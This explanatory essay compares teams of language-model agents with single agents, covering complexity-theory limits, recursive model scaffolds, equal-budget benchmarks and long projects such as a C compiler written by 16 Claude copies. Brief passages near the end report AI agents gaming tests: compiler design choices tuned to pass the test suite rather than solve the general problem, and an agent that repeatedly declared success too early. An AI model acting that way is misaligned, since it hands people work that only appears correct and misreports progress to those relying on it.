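As of August 2026, nobody had proved that a single pass must fail on long lists of swaps with five cups. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most experts believe, no transformer of the kind described above can track the ball in one pass through lists of every length. If they are the same, a fixed number of rounds is enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody knows whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The claim that a chain of thought lets these transformers solve more problems thus depends on an unproven conjecture, as does Xu and Sato's claim that loops can do more than the same number of written steps.

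Conjectures about the limits of computation can turn out to be false. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, as Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*. Other conjectures have been confirmed. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes AI proofs of several limits on computation that had seemed too hard to prove, and he expects a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous open conjecture in the field, before long.

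Some limits can be proven without relying on a conjecture. Suppose there are only two cups and each instruction is either "swap" or "leave". The ball's final position then depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, a problem called parity. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can't compute parity without majority gates, and a transformer whose precision doesn't grow with the input is no more powerful than such a circuit without those gates. So it can't solve the two-cup game in one pass for instruction lists of every length.

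### Agents that each hold part of the input

The tree is a special case of a more general theory of teams. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) models a team as transformers that each receive a separate part of the input. At each step, an agent can write a token for itself, send one to another agent or send one to everybody. A manager gives the final answer. Size is the total number of steps by all agents. Depth is the length of the longest sequence of steps in which each must wait for the one before it, so it roughly corresponds to the waiting time.

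The table gives the growth rates for three kinds of task. In recall, the agents look for one entry in a long list. In state tracking, they follow something through a series of changes, such as the position of a ball hidden under one of several cups as the cups are moved. In multi-hop reasoning, each answer determines the next question, as in "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" Here N is the length of the input, w is the number of agents and k is the number of hops in the question.

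| Task | Depth | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking | N/w + log w | w |
| Multi-hop reasoning | k | k |

In a recall task, only the agent that has the entry needs to report it. The team can handle a longer list with almost no communication, but a single agent whose context window held the whole list would be just as fast.

A team of agents can track state faster than a single agent. With 1,024 swaps and 32 agents, each agent works through 32 swaps, and five rounds then combine the results, for a depth of about 37 instead of 1,024, but every agent has to send at least one message. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that no team of this size can achieve a lower depth, apart from the logarithmic term, which here is the five combining rounds.

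Extra agents don't speed up multi-hop reasoning in the worst case. Suppose the question is who George's friend's boss is, and one agent has been given the friend's name while another has been given a list of people's bosses. The second agent can't look up the boss until the first has identified the friend. A longer question of this kind can require a message between the two agents at every hop.

They also prove that a single agent can imitate any team by taking each member's turn one after another, using the same total number of steps up to a constant factor. A team can therefore finish sooner or hold more text, but in principle it can't solve a problem that a single agent with enough time and a large enough context window could not.

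Voting uses copies inefficiently on this kind of task. Suppose each voter reads the whole input but can write only about log N tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that the number of voters needed to get parity right every time grows almost exponentially with a power of N, while a tree needs only N agents and the same depth. Unlike earlier work on the limits of voting, their proof doesn't rely on unproved conjectures about TC⁰. The result does depend on the token limit, since a single voter that could write N tokens could compute parity alone.

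### Errors in the tree and tests with Llama

These theorems assume agents that make no mistakes. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also calculate what happens to parity when each call gives the wrong answer with probability ε, independently of the others. If each call combines k results and the tree has M calls in total, the final answer is wrong with probability

(1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴹ)/2, where M = (N − 1)/(k − 1)

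The formula takes this form because two wrong calls cancel each other out. For 512 bits and an error rate of 0.1% per call, a tree that combines two results at a time needs 511 calls and is wrong 32% of the time. Combining eight at a time needs 73 calls and gives a wrong answer about 7% of the time, if the larger calls are no less accurate. As with MAKER's steps, the best size for a call depends on how quickly accuracy falls as calls get larger.

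The researchers tested such teams with two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote the communication rules themselves and told each copy its role. On parity with up to 512 bits, the tree was consistently more accurate than a vote of eight copies that each read the whole string, and its lead grew as the strings got longer. Workers that reported to one manager did better than the vote but worse than the tree. On multi-hop questions with up to 20 hops and 500 facts, a team that looked up one fact at a time usually beat the vote, though not always on the shortest questions.

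The waiting times mostly followed the theory, but they rose slightly with very many messages because the copies kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure. The results are reasonable evidence that pretrained models can follow these schemes. They don't show whether one copy would do as well if given as many tokens as the whole team used, because the main comparison was with a vote.

One test, almost the same as the cup game, used five balls in five bins and four to twelve swaps. Judging by the prompts, the workers formed a chain rather than the tree described above. Each worker applied one swap to the positions left by the previous worker, and the manager copied the last worker's answer. The test therefore doesn't show whether the copies could combine swaps without knowing where the balls were.

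### A model that calls itself on parts of a long input

In the Llama tests, people decided how to split the input, but *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves that to the model. The paper's scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The main instance receives only basic information about the input, such as its length and first few lines, and writes code to search the text, split it and call a model on the pieces. A short loop can start thousands of such calls. The code stores the results in other variables, and the main instance receives only a shortened version of whatever the code prints. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the context window.

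Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5, whose context window holds 272,000 tokens, as the main instance and the smaller GPT-5-mini for most of the calls on pieces. One test had questions about program code. Another had questions whose answers lay in several documents from a set of 1,000, which totaled 6 to 11 million tokens. A third, OOLONG, required classifying nearly every line of a text and counting the results. A fourth, OOLONG-Pairs, required comparing nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per task.

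| Method | Code | Documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Summarising whenever the window fills up | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Python session, no calls to models | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| One level of calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
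| Up to three levels of calls | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

Much of the improvement did not require extra copies of the model. On the code and document questions, one copy that kept the input outside its context window and searched it with Python did nearly as well as the full system. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on the document questions when the input was in a file.

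Calls to other instances mattered more when the task required understanding every line. On OOLONG, the main instance without these calls had to rely on keywords and did worse than GPT-5 alone. On OOLONG-Pairs, the inputs were only 32,000 tokens long and fit easily into GPT-5's window, so the gain came from handling the text better, not from fitting more of it in. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so its exact scores are uncertain.

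The costs are averages, and individual runs varied widely. The median run cost less than a single call to GPT-5, but a few runs in which the system had trouble finding an answer raised the average. On OOLONG with two levels, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25.

More levels of recursion helped GPT-5 but did not always help a weaker model. With the open model Qwen3-Coder in every role, the OOLONG score was 48.0 with one level, 26.0 with two and 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to syntax errors, which spread when the called instances also have to write code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports similar problems, including redundant calls, answers in the wrong format, long delays and sharply rising token use.

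### How much deep recursion adds

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a simpler system theoretically. An instance can pause and call a new instance on a subproblem, and the new instance can do the same. Each new instance returns only its answer to its caller. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such a system as a stack of text frames in which the running instance reads only the top frame. The scaffold stores the rest, so the stack can grow far beyond the context window.

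Suppose the context window holds S tokens and the input fits inside it. An instance that writes until the window is full can solve only problems that take at most about S² steps. If it can summarise its work and clear the window, it can solve any problem that needs up to about S units of memory, however long that takes. Adding any fixed number of levels of calls does not expand the set of problems the system can solve. With unlimited levels, it can solve any problem that takes up to about 2ˢ steps.

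Deep recursion is thus provably stronger than filling a single window once. Whether it is stronger than summarising depends on another conjecture, that some problems solvable in exponential time can't be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. More elaborate scaffolds add no further power under the same limits on window and depth. The power of deep recursion may be of little practical use, since the system may need exponentially many levels and may solve the same subproblem repeatedly.

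According to the theory, an orchestrator with one level of subagents can do no more than one instance that takes good notes. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' tests, one level of calls scored 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs and summarising scored 0.1. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns an ideal instance that keeps exactly the right notes and can still access the input, while a real model that summarises a long text loses details it will need later.

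### From possible to reliable

All these theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a particular weak model will carry out each step correctly. A copy can fail on a single move even with the right strategy in its prompt, as happened in Checkers Jumping.

Yang, Srebro and Li trained small models to use recursion. For Go on a 4×4 board, they trained a model with about 3 million parameters on the complete searches of an exact solver. The recursive model reproduced 91.8% of searches of the usual length, compared with 73.4% for the same model trained to write everything in one context. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% and the single-context model 1.0%. Recursion helped a great deal, but the model still failed on most of the longer searches, even though they follow the same procedure.

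They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve logic puzzles by trying an assignment and going back if it failed. It solved 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones, but only 64% of hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. Much larger models without this training scored close to chance on the hard puzzles. The comparison favours the small model because it had learned a search method that people chose for this task.

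Dividing a problem well can be as hard as solving its parts. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long problems with interdependent parts. The recursive system raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, with large gains in chess and logic, but the mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%.

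## Teams against a single agent on an equal budget

In theory, a single agent can imitate any team by taking each member's turn itself, in about the same total number of steps. A team of real models may still do better, either because it uses more compute or because it uses the same compute more effectively. The best-known results in favour of teams don't separate these two explanations.

### Results in which the team spent more

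Anthropic's research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test in June 2025, according to the company's account, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic*. An orchestrator plans the research, saves the plan outside its context, and starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The orchestrator was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, so most of the team was weaker than the single Opus 4 agent it beat. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the task among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

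Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. Dividing 15 by 4 gives the ratio of 3.75 that Epoch AI cites. Both figures seem to be general averages, so the ratio on the test itself may have differed.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, cite another of Anthropic's figures, that token use alone explains 80% of the variance in the research system's performance. This correlation fits the view that a team is mainly a way to use more tokens on a question, but it doesn't show that a single agent would have done as well with the same number of tokens. On the board-member question, the single agent apparently failed because it searched slowly, not because it ran out of tokens.

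In October 2026, Anthropic added dynamic workflows to Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. According to Digital Matters' *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the main agent writes a small program that starts the other agents, groups them into phases and passes results from one phase to the next. The program directs the run, and the main agent can't send its workers follow-up questions. The customer pays for every agent's tokens, plus $0.08 per session-hour. The version for programmers runs tens to hundreds of subagents in one session, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, while the hosted service allows up to 1,000 per run.

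To demonstrate its workflow feature, Anthropic hid 70 bugs in a codebase of 116,000 lines. A single agent found between 14 and 27 of them per run, while a workflow consistently found 66 (杨, 2026, *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流*). Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026) reports this as a rise from about 39% to 94%, using the single agent's best run. Neither report states what either approach cost, and a workflow with many agents could easily have cost ten times as much as the single agent.

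A bug hunt divides well among several agents. At roughly ten tokens per line, the codebase would exceed a million tokens, which is a lot for one agent to read carefully in one session. Most bugs are also independent of one another, so the agents' results need little reconciling.

A fairer comparison would have pooled the bugs found in several single-agent runs. If each run found a random 27 of the 70 bugs, six runs would together find about 66. If each found a random 14, finding that many would take thirteen runs. Copies of one model tend to overlook the same bugs, so more runs would be needed than these figures suggest, and some bugs might never turn up. It is therefore unclear whether the workflow would beat a pool of single runs at the same price. The reported counts also leave out false alarms, which a developer would have to read and dismiss.

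### One budget, five arrangements

In a December 2025 preprint, Kim and Liu, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks covering financial analysis, web research, planning in a game (PlanCraft) and office work. They kept the task prompts, tools and token budget the same and changed only the model and the way the agents worked together.

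The researchers compared a single agent with independent agents, a centralized team under an orchestrator, a decentralized team of peers, and a hybrid of the centralized and decentralized designs. The orchestrator reviews the workers' results before combining them, and the peers discuss the task over several rounds.

With a fixed budget, a team has to use some of its tokens for communication. Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens and the orchestrator uses 20,000 of them to write instructions and read reports. Four workers then have 20,000 tokens each. This split can work well for financial analysis, because one worker can study revenue while another studies costs. In PlanCraft, however, every step changes which steps are possible next. Each worker has to understand the current position before it can plan, and it has to do both with a fifth of the single agent's budget.

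This helps explain why centralized teams gained so much on financial analysis while every team lost on PlanCraft, the independent agents most of all. The changes are relative, so the 80.9% gain would raise a score of 35% to 63%, and the largest loss, 70%, would lower the same score to about 11%. On web research, the decentralized team gained 9.2% and the centralized team only 0.2%. Kim and Liu suggest that peers do better there because the search can go in many directions. Teams also did worse on tasks that require many tools, which they again attribute to the small budget left for each agent.

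The 17.2-fold error amplification by independent agents can't be a ratio of overall failure rates. If a single agent fails on half its tasks, a team can fail at most twice as often. So a high amplification figure doesn't by itself mean the team fails on most tasks.

Using the same prompts for every arrangement makes the comparison cleaner but may underestimate how well a carefully tuned team performs. Anthropic's early research agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question and distracted each other with updates. According to the account Willison quotes, the engineers corrected such behaviour mainly by rewriting the prompts.

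### The 45% threshold

The 2026 version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, extends it to 260 configurations and six benchmarks. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues report that the single agent's score was the most robust predictor of whether a team would help. Above a certain score (about 45% in the preprint), extra agents rarely improved the result and could make it worse.

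A simple calculation with invented figures shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a team solves 20% of the tasks on which the single agent fails, but spoils 24% of those on which it succeeds, for example because a detail gets lost between agents. If the single agent solves a share p of the tasks, the team's net gain is

0.20(1 − p) − 0.24p

The team gains 6.8 points if the single agent scores 30%, breaks even at about 45%, and loses 10.8 points at 70%. A better orchestrator, or a task that is easier to divide, would change both percentages and move the break-even point.

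Kim and colleagues tested the threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it correctly predicted the effect of extra agents in 94% of the validation configurations. This result would be less impressive if nearly all the single agents had scored above the threshold, because always advising against a team would then have been right almost as often.

Their full statistical model also uses measures of how the agents coordinate. It explains about 37% of the variation in performance on data not used to fit it (cross-validated R² of 0.373, compared with 0.513 in the preprint). Even so, it correctly predicted the best of five arrangements in 87% of held-out configurations. This is possible because picking the best arrangement doesn't require predicting the scores accurately.

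Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule" rather than a universal scaling principle. A developer can use it to judge whether a team is worth trying on a familiar kind of task. But two validation benchmarks are too few to show that the threshold is the same score for every task and scaffold, and the calculation above gives a reason to expect it to vary.

### Building software at equal cost

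Software is harder to divide than research because the parts have to work together. Vals AI, a company that tests models, had single agents and teams build the same 50 web applications from written specifications. Each team had an orchestrator and up to five subagents. KIberblick's *Agenten-Teams* (2026) gives the share of tests the applications passed.

| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent | Team | Cost of the team relative to the single agent |
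|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | 1.8 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | 2.2 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | 5.1 times |

Each configuration ran only once, and only the first difference is too large to be easily explained by chance. A developer could also have gained those points by running a single GPT-6 Sol agent at maximum effort, which scored 89.0%, more than the team at medium effort. The cost figures compare each team only with the single agent in the same row, so they don't show which of these two options was cheaper.

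Lyu and colleagues compared a team of agents with a single agent at equal cost. The agents built whole programs and libraries, which the researchers scored with tests that the agents couldn't see. For the main comparison, they drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In the team version, the main agent could run up to 20 subagents at once but decided whether to use any. The researchers scored the unfinished code every five minutes, which let them compare the two versions after any given amount of spending.

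Lyu and colleagues found that, with three generations of OpenAI's GPT Sol models, teams ended up passing about 1 to 5 percentage points more tests than single agents, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agents did as well or better. A smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 showed similar patterns.

On ProgramBench, the teams gained mostly on hard tasks. An agent receives a program's documentation and a copy it can run, and has to rewrite the program from scratch. One task is to rewrite atlas, a tool for managing the structure of databases. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its version passed its own checks, but that version passed only 47% of the hidden tests. With subagents, the score was 77%.

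Lyu and colleagues then told the single agent to try all the original program's commands, options and input formats and record the results before writing any code, then check its own version against those results. With this instruction, the single agent reached 75%, at a fraction of the team's cost. Most of the subagents' contribution on atlas was therefore extra checking, which one agent could do just as well when a person told it to. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, reached 88% on atlas without the instruction, and subagents added only 2 points.

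On NL2Repo, which provides a written specification but no working program to compare against, the gain was not concentrated on hard tasks. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the subagents' extra checks were less useful without such a program.

Teams did better when neither they nor the single agent could stop early. On three hard ProgramBench tasks, the researchers told the agents to continue each time they stopped, until they had used a budget of up to 20 hours of agent time. As its conversation grew, the single agent kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. The team overtook it late in the run, even at equal cost, except where the team's code broke. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a team run cost about $500 on average, compared with less than $20 for a run that ended when the agent considered the task finished.

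Some of the team's advantage came from starting each subagent with an empty context, which can also be done with a single agent. Lyu and colleagues handed the single agent's code to a series of new sessions, each with an empty conversation. On all three tasks, this led to faster early progress than continuing the old conversation. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it also produced a clearly better final result on delta, a program that displays the differences between files.

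The remaining difference seems to depend on how the agents organised the code. Teams wrote more files and shorter functions. They clearly led on delta, where the single agent had put nearly all its code in one file, but they led only slightly or fell behind where the single agent had divided its code into modules. Part of this advantage came from the prompt, because the researchers had told the teams in the long runs to give each subagent its own module. The researchers had also chosen three tasks on which a single agent passed only about half the tests. Teams can therefore outperform a single agent on an equal budget in long, hard projects, but three tasks chosen this way don't show how often they do.

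### A strong planner with weak searchers

Anthropic's research system had a strong orchestrator and weaker subagents. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this arrangement is a good way to use limited capability.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes teams with one orchestrator and a few specialised subagents that communicate little. The tasks resembled those in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools such as web search. Teams of small models consistently beat much larger single models, even when the large models had direct access to tools. Scores improved most when the orchestrator reasoned at length, while longer reasoning by the subagents helped little and sometimes lowered the score.

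In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) varied the planner and searcher roles separately. The planner breaks a question into smaller ones and gives each to a searcher, which sees only its own question and returns a short report. The planner can send out more questions after reading the reports. When it decides it has enough evidence, another model writes the final answer.

Suppose the question is who Queen Victoria's paternal grandmother was. A good planner first sends the query "Who was Queen Victoria's father?", and the answer is Prince Edward, Duke of Kent. Its next query is "Who was the mother of Prince Edward, Duke of Kent?", and the answer is Queen Charlotte. Even a weak searcher can probably look up both facts. A poor planner might send "Victoria's grandmother" and get her maternal grandmother, Augusta. Or its second query might be "Who was his mother?", which the second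 searcher can't answer because its input doesn't show whom "his" refers to. A better searcher would help little with either mistake.

Cai and colleagues tested the system on five sets of questions that each require several facts. Replacing a weak planner with a strong one raised the share of exactly correct answers by about 11 points when the searcher was a tiny model, Qwen3-1.7B. Using stronger searchers raised it by only about 2.6 points when the planner was fixed as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

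The difference may be smaller in other teams, because the two tests had different starting points. A capable planner may ask questions so simple that almost any searcher can answer them, and better searchers might matter more with a weak planner. The planner also interprets the reports and decides when to stop, so the 11 points reflect more than its skill at dividing questions.

Small models used as searchers usually succeed when the first search finds the answer. They have more trouble recognising that a search has failed and wording a better one. Cai and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B on successful searches, including some by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that needed a second attempt. To ensure the second attempt was necessary, they kept only cases in which the stronger model failed when limited to one search. After training, Qwen3-1.7B was as accurate in the searcher role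 as a frontier model and used 37% fewer tokens.

Teams in which one model filled both roles also scored higher than a single agent, by 4.5 to 8.6 points at six model sizes. This may overstate the benefit of dividing the roles, because the single agent wrote its own final answer, while a separate model wrote the team's. In the tests of planners and searchers, that model was Qwen3-32B. If it was also used here, a much larger model wrote the final answers for teams of the smallest models.

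These gains seem to conflict with the losses on PlanCraft, since each step of the grandmother question also depends on the last. The teams probably differ in what they divide. In Cai and colleagues' system, the planner keeps the whole line of reasoning in one context and delegates only the searches to agents that read the long documents and send back short answers. In PlanCraft, most of the work is reasoning, so a team that divides the work has to divide the reasoning too.

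The results on tools also seem to conflict. Kim and Liu found that coordination hurt teams most on tasks with many tools, but teams of small models won on the GAIA-style tasks, which also rely heavily on tools. One likely reason is that the agents in those teams exchanged few messages. The comparisons also differed, since Kim and Liu gave teams and single agents the same number of tokens, while the workshop study compared small models with much larger ones. Tokens from a small model usually cost much less, so a team of small models can use many more for the same money. Such a team could therefore win when both sides have the same amount of money to spend, even if it would lose with the same number of tokens.

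Both studies of roles suggest that when every agent in a team uses a weak model, the planner limits the team's performance. A developer who can afford only one copy of a stronger model should probably use it as the orchestrator. Such a team can be cheap and capable, but its success is poor evidence that weak copies can plan for themselves.

### When to fold subagents into one agent

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommended that many companies use fewer subagents. Anthropic's staff had compared designs at several companies and found that a single agent with skills, which are sets of instructions it loads when a task requires them, often did better work than a team of subagents. It also often cost less and finished sooner. The agent with skills frequently beat a single agent with one very long prompt too, so part of the gain came from keeping irrelevant instructions out of the context.

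One company used a dozen specialist subagents for customer service, which made it hard to give customers a consistent experience and caused delays that annoyed people. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) lists other problems that Anthropic describes: details get lost whenever one agent summarises its work for another, teams build subagents with overlapping duties, and each team improves its own part while nobody measures the overall result. One customer reported that a single agent was about twice as fast as the earlier team of agents.

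This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the companies are anonymous and a redesign benefits from what the developers learned from the first version, regardless of how many agents it uses. Still, the advice agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that capable models gain less from teams. Anthropic also says that much of the structure in these systems handled work that the model no longer needed help with.

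Anthropic still recommends subagents when a single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills up, or when several tasks can run in parallel and their contexts can be thrown away afterwards. It also recommends them when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

Dynamic workflows fit the second situation. Digital Matters recommends them for jobs with many similar pieces, such as reading 300 documents or auditing 400 web pages, and a single agent for small jobs. The teams that Anthropic advises against are often divided like a company's departments, with one subagent for invoices, another for shipping and a third for returns. A customer who wants a refund for a parcel that never arrived may need all three, and the invoice agent may never receive the information that the parcel was lost.

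## Sixteen Claudes writing a compiler: long projects by agent teams

The longest runs by Lyu and colleagues lasted up to 20 hours. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a two-week project. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. They wrote it in Rust, another programming language, without internet access. After nearly 2,000 sessions, costing just under $20,000, they had produced about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor.

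An average session cost about $10. The copies wrote 140 million tokens, but the finished compiler contains perhaps a million, assuming roughly ten tokens per line. Most of the spending therefore went into reading, testing, notes and code that later sessions replaced.

### A loop, locks and no orchestrator

Each copy worked in a container, an isolated environment with its own version of the code. Whenever a session ended, a short script started another with the same prompt and an empty context. The prompt told the copy to break the problem into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect.

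The copies chose their own tasks, without an orchestrator. A copy claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, such as one named for handling "if" statements. The copies shared code through Git, a program that tracks changes. If two copies claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. When a copy finished, it merged the other copies' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its task file. The changes often conflicted, but the copies could usually reconcile them.

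A new session had no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the copies to keep progress files up to date. Copies stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. Usually, a copy took on what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. A few had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, making the compiler faster or writing documentation.

This worked well while there were many separate problems. A compiler test suite contains hundreds of independent tests, and each copy could pick a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each copy tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite.

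### Sixteen copies on one bug

Compiling the Linux kernel is one large task, so it didn't divide this way. Running 16 copies didn't help, because every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the other copies' fixes.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to get the copies making progress again. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again. For example, if Claude's compiler gets one of 64 files wrong, halving the suspect files each time finds the bad one in six tests. This let the copies work on different bugs in different files.

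Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. To find them, the team had to use delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing case until only the parts that cause the failure remain.

The copies could use GCC to split up much of the kernel work, so that work no longer counted as one long task in METR's sense. A person came up with the idea of using GCC this way. The method also requires a correct compiler for the same language, so it would not have worked for a new kind of program.

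### What the person supplied

Carlini specified that the compiler had to work without outside code libraries, be compatible with GCC, compile Linux and support several kinds of processor. Carlini also required it to use a form of intermediate code that makes it easier to optimise a program in several passes, but did not explain how to build this. The copies worked out the details and chose most of their own tasks.

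Carlini put the most effort into the tests and the rest of the copies' environment. This included looking for good compiler test suites, writing scripts that checked whether open-source programs compiled, watching for mistakes and designing new tests to catch them. The test output had to be short so that it didn't fill the context window. Because the copies had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each copy always ran the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, and the samples differed between copies so that together they covered all the tests.

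Carlini therefore did part of an orchestrator's job by deciding what counted as progress and dividing the kernel work when the copies could not.

### Where the project stopped improving

The finished compiler could build large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video game Doom. But it failed on some projects, and the programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations off. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable file, still had bugs, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's instead.

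The copies never got their compiler to handle the first stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. The kernel starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for this stage to 32 kilobytes, but Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes. The finished compiler calls GCC for this part instead.

Near the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, and tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but only partly succeeded. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus could do.

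Lyu and colleagues identified how such damage happens in their own long runs. In many cases, an agent changes code that handles all input, typically to catch errors, and the program then rejects valid input. One team was rebuilding a compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. Its main agent added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line. The agent then ran 27 tests, but all of them used one-line programs, so none revealed the error.

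Single agents make the same kind of mistake. Edits like this caused 15 of the 22 breaks that Lyu and colleagues could explain in team runs, and 15 of the 27 in single-agent runs. But teams broke their code more often and more severely. Two of 30 long team runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs.

Dividing the work can also mean that no agent writes something the parts need. In another test, a main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the language Lua and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the interpreter's record of which functions were running, and no agent had provided it. The team's version failed 76 tests that the single agent's version passed, 69 of them because of this omission.

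### Was it the team or the model?

Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude 4 models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. The scaffold may have improved too, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a team of 16 could not make up for a model that was slightly too weak.

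Carlini reports no run with a single copy on the same budget. One copy could have run the same 2,000 sessions one after another, since the model started every session with an empty context and learned about earlier work from files. At the same pace, this would have taken about 32 weeks instead of two, but it would have avoided merge conflicts and the problem of 16 copies overwriting each other's kernel fixes. The team's main advantage was therefore probably speed. The loop, the progress files and the tests allowed the project to grow far beyond a single context window, and they would also work with one copy.

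Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read the project's code and history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he found that the first major change to the code set out almost the whole basic architecture. One session probably made that change, in which case the 16 copies never had to agree on a plan.

The compiler's design is also standard. Lattner calls the result "a competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team, and found nothing new in it. The design closely resembles GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, and Lattner thinks the code of both was in Claude's training data. The copies had no internet access, but they had very likely already learned from that code.

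Lattner also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem, and expects the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite. A copy that gets feedback only from tests tends to fix what they measure, and it treats an incorrect program that passes them as progress.

Lattner credits the project with keeping a consistent architecture across many subsystems, which earlier coding tools had not done. This is evidence of strategic coherence, but a project with no textbook design would be a much harder test. Every copy had learned in training how a compiler should be structured, so all of them could follow the same plan without discussing it.

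### Hundreds of agents building a browser

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried something similar with many more agents. The agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code, according to Lin's January 2026 post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* gives a fuller account of the arrangements that failed.

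Wilson Lin, who ran the project, began with a single agent using Claude Opus 4.5. The agent wrote a detailed plan, and Lin kept telling it to continue. It wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the project and repeatedly declared success far too early. Lin then had it divide the work so that several agents could run in parallel. The work went faster, but the results were hardly better, because the agents couldn't communicate or comment on the project as a whole.

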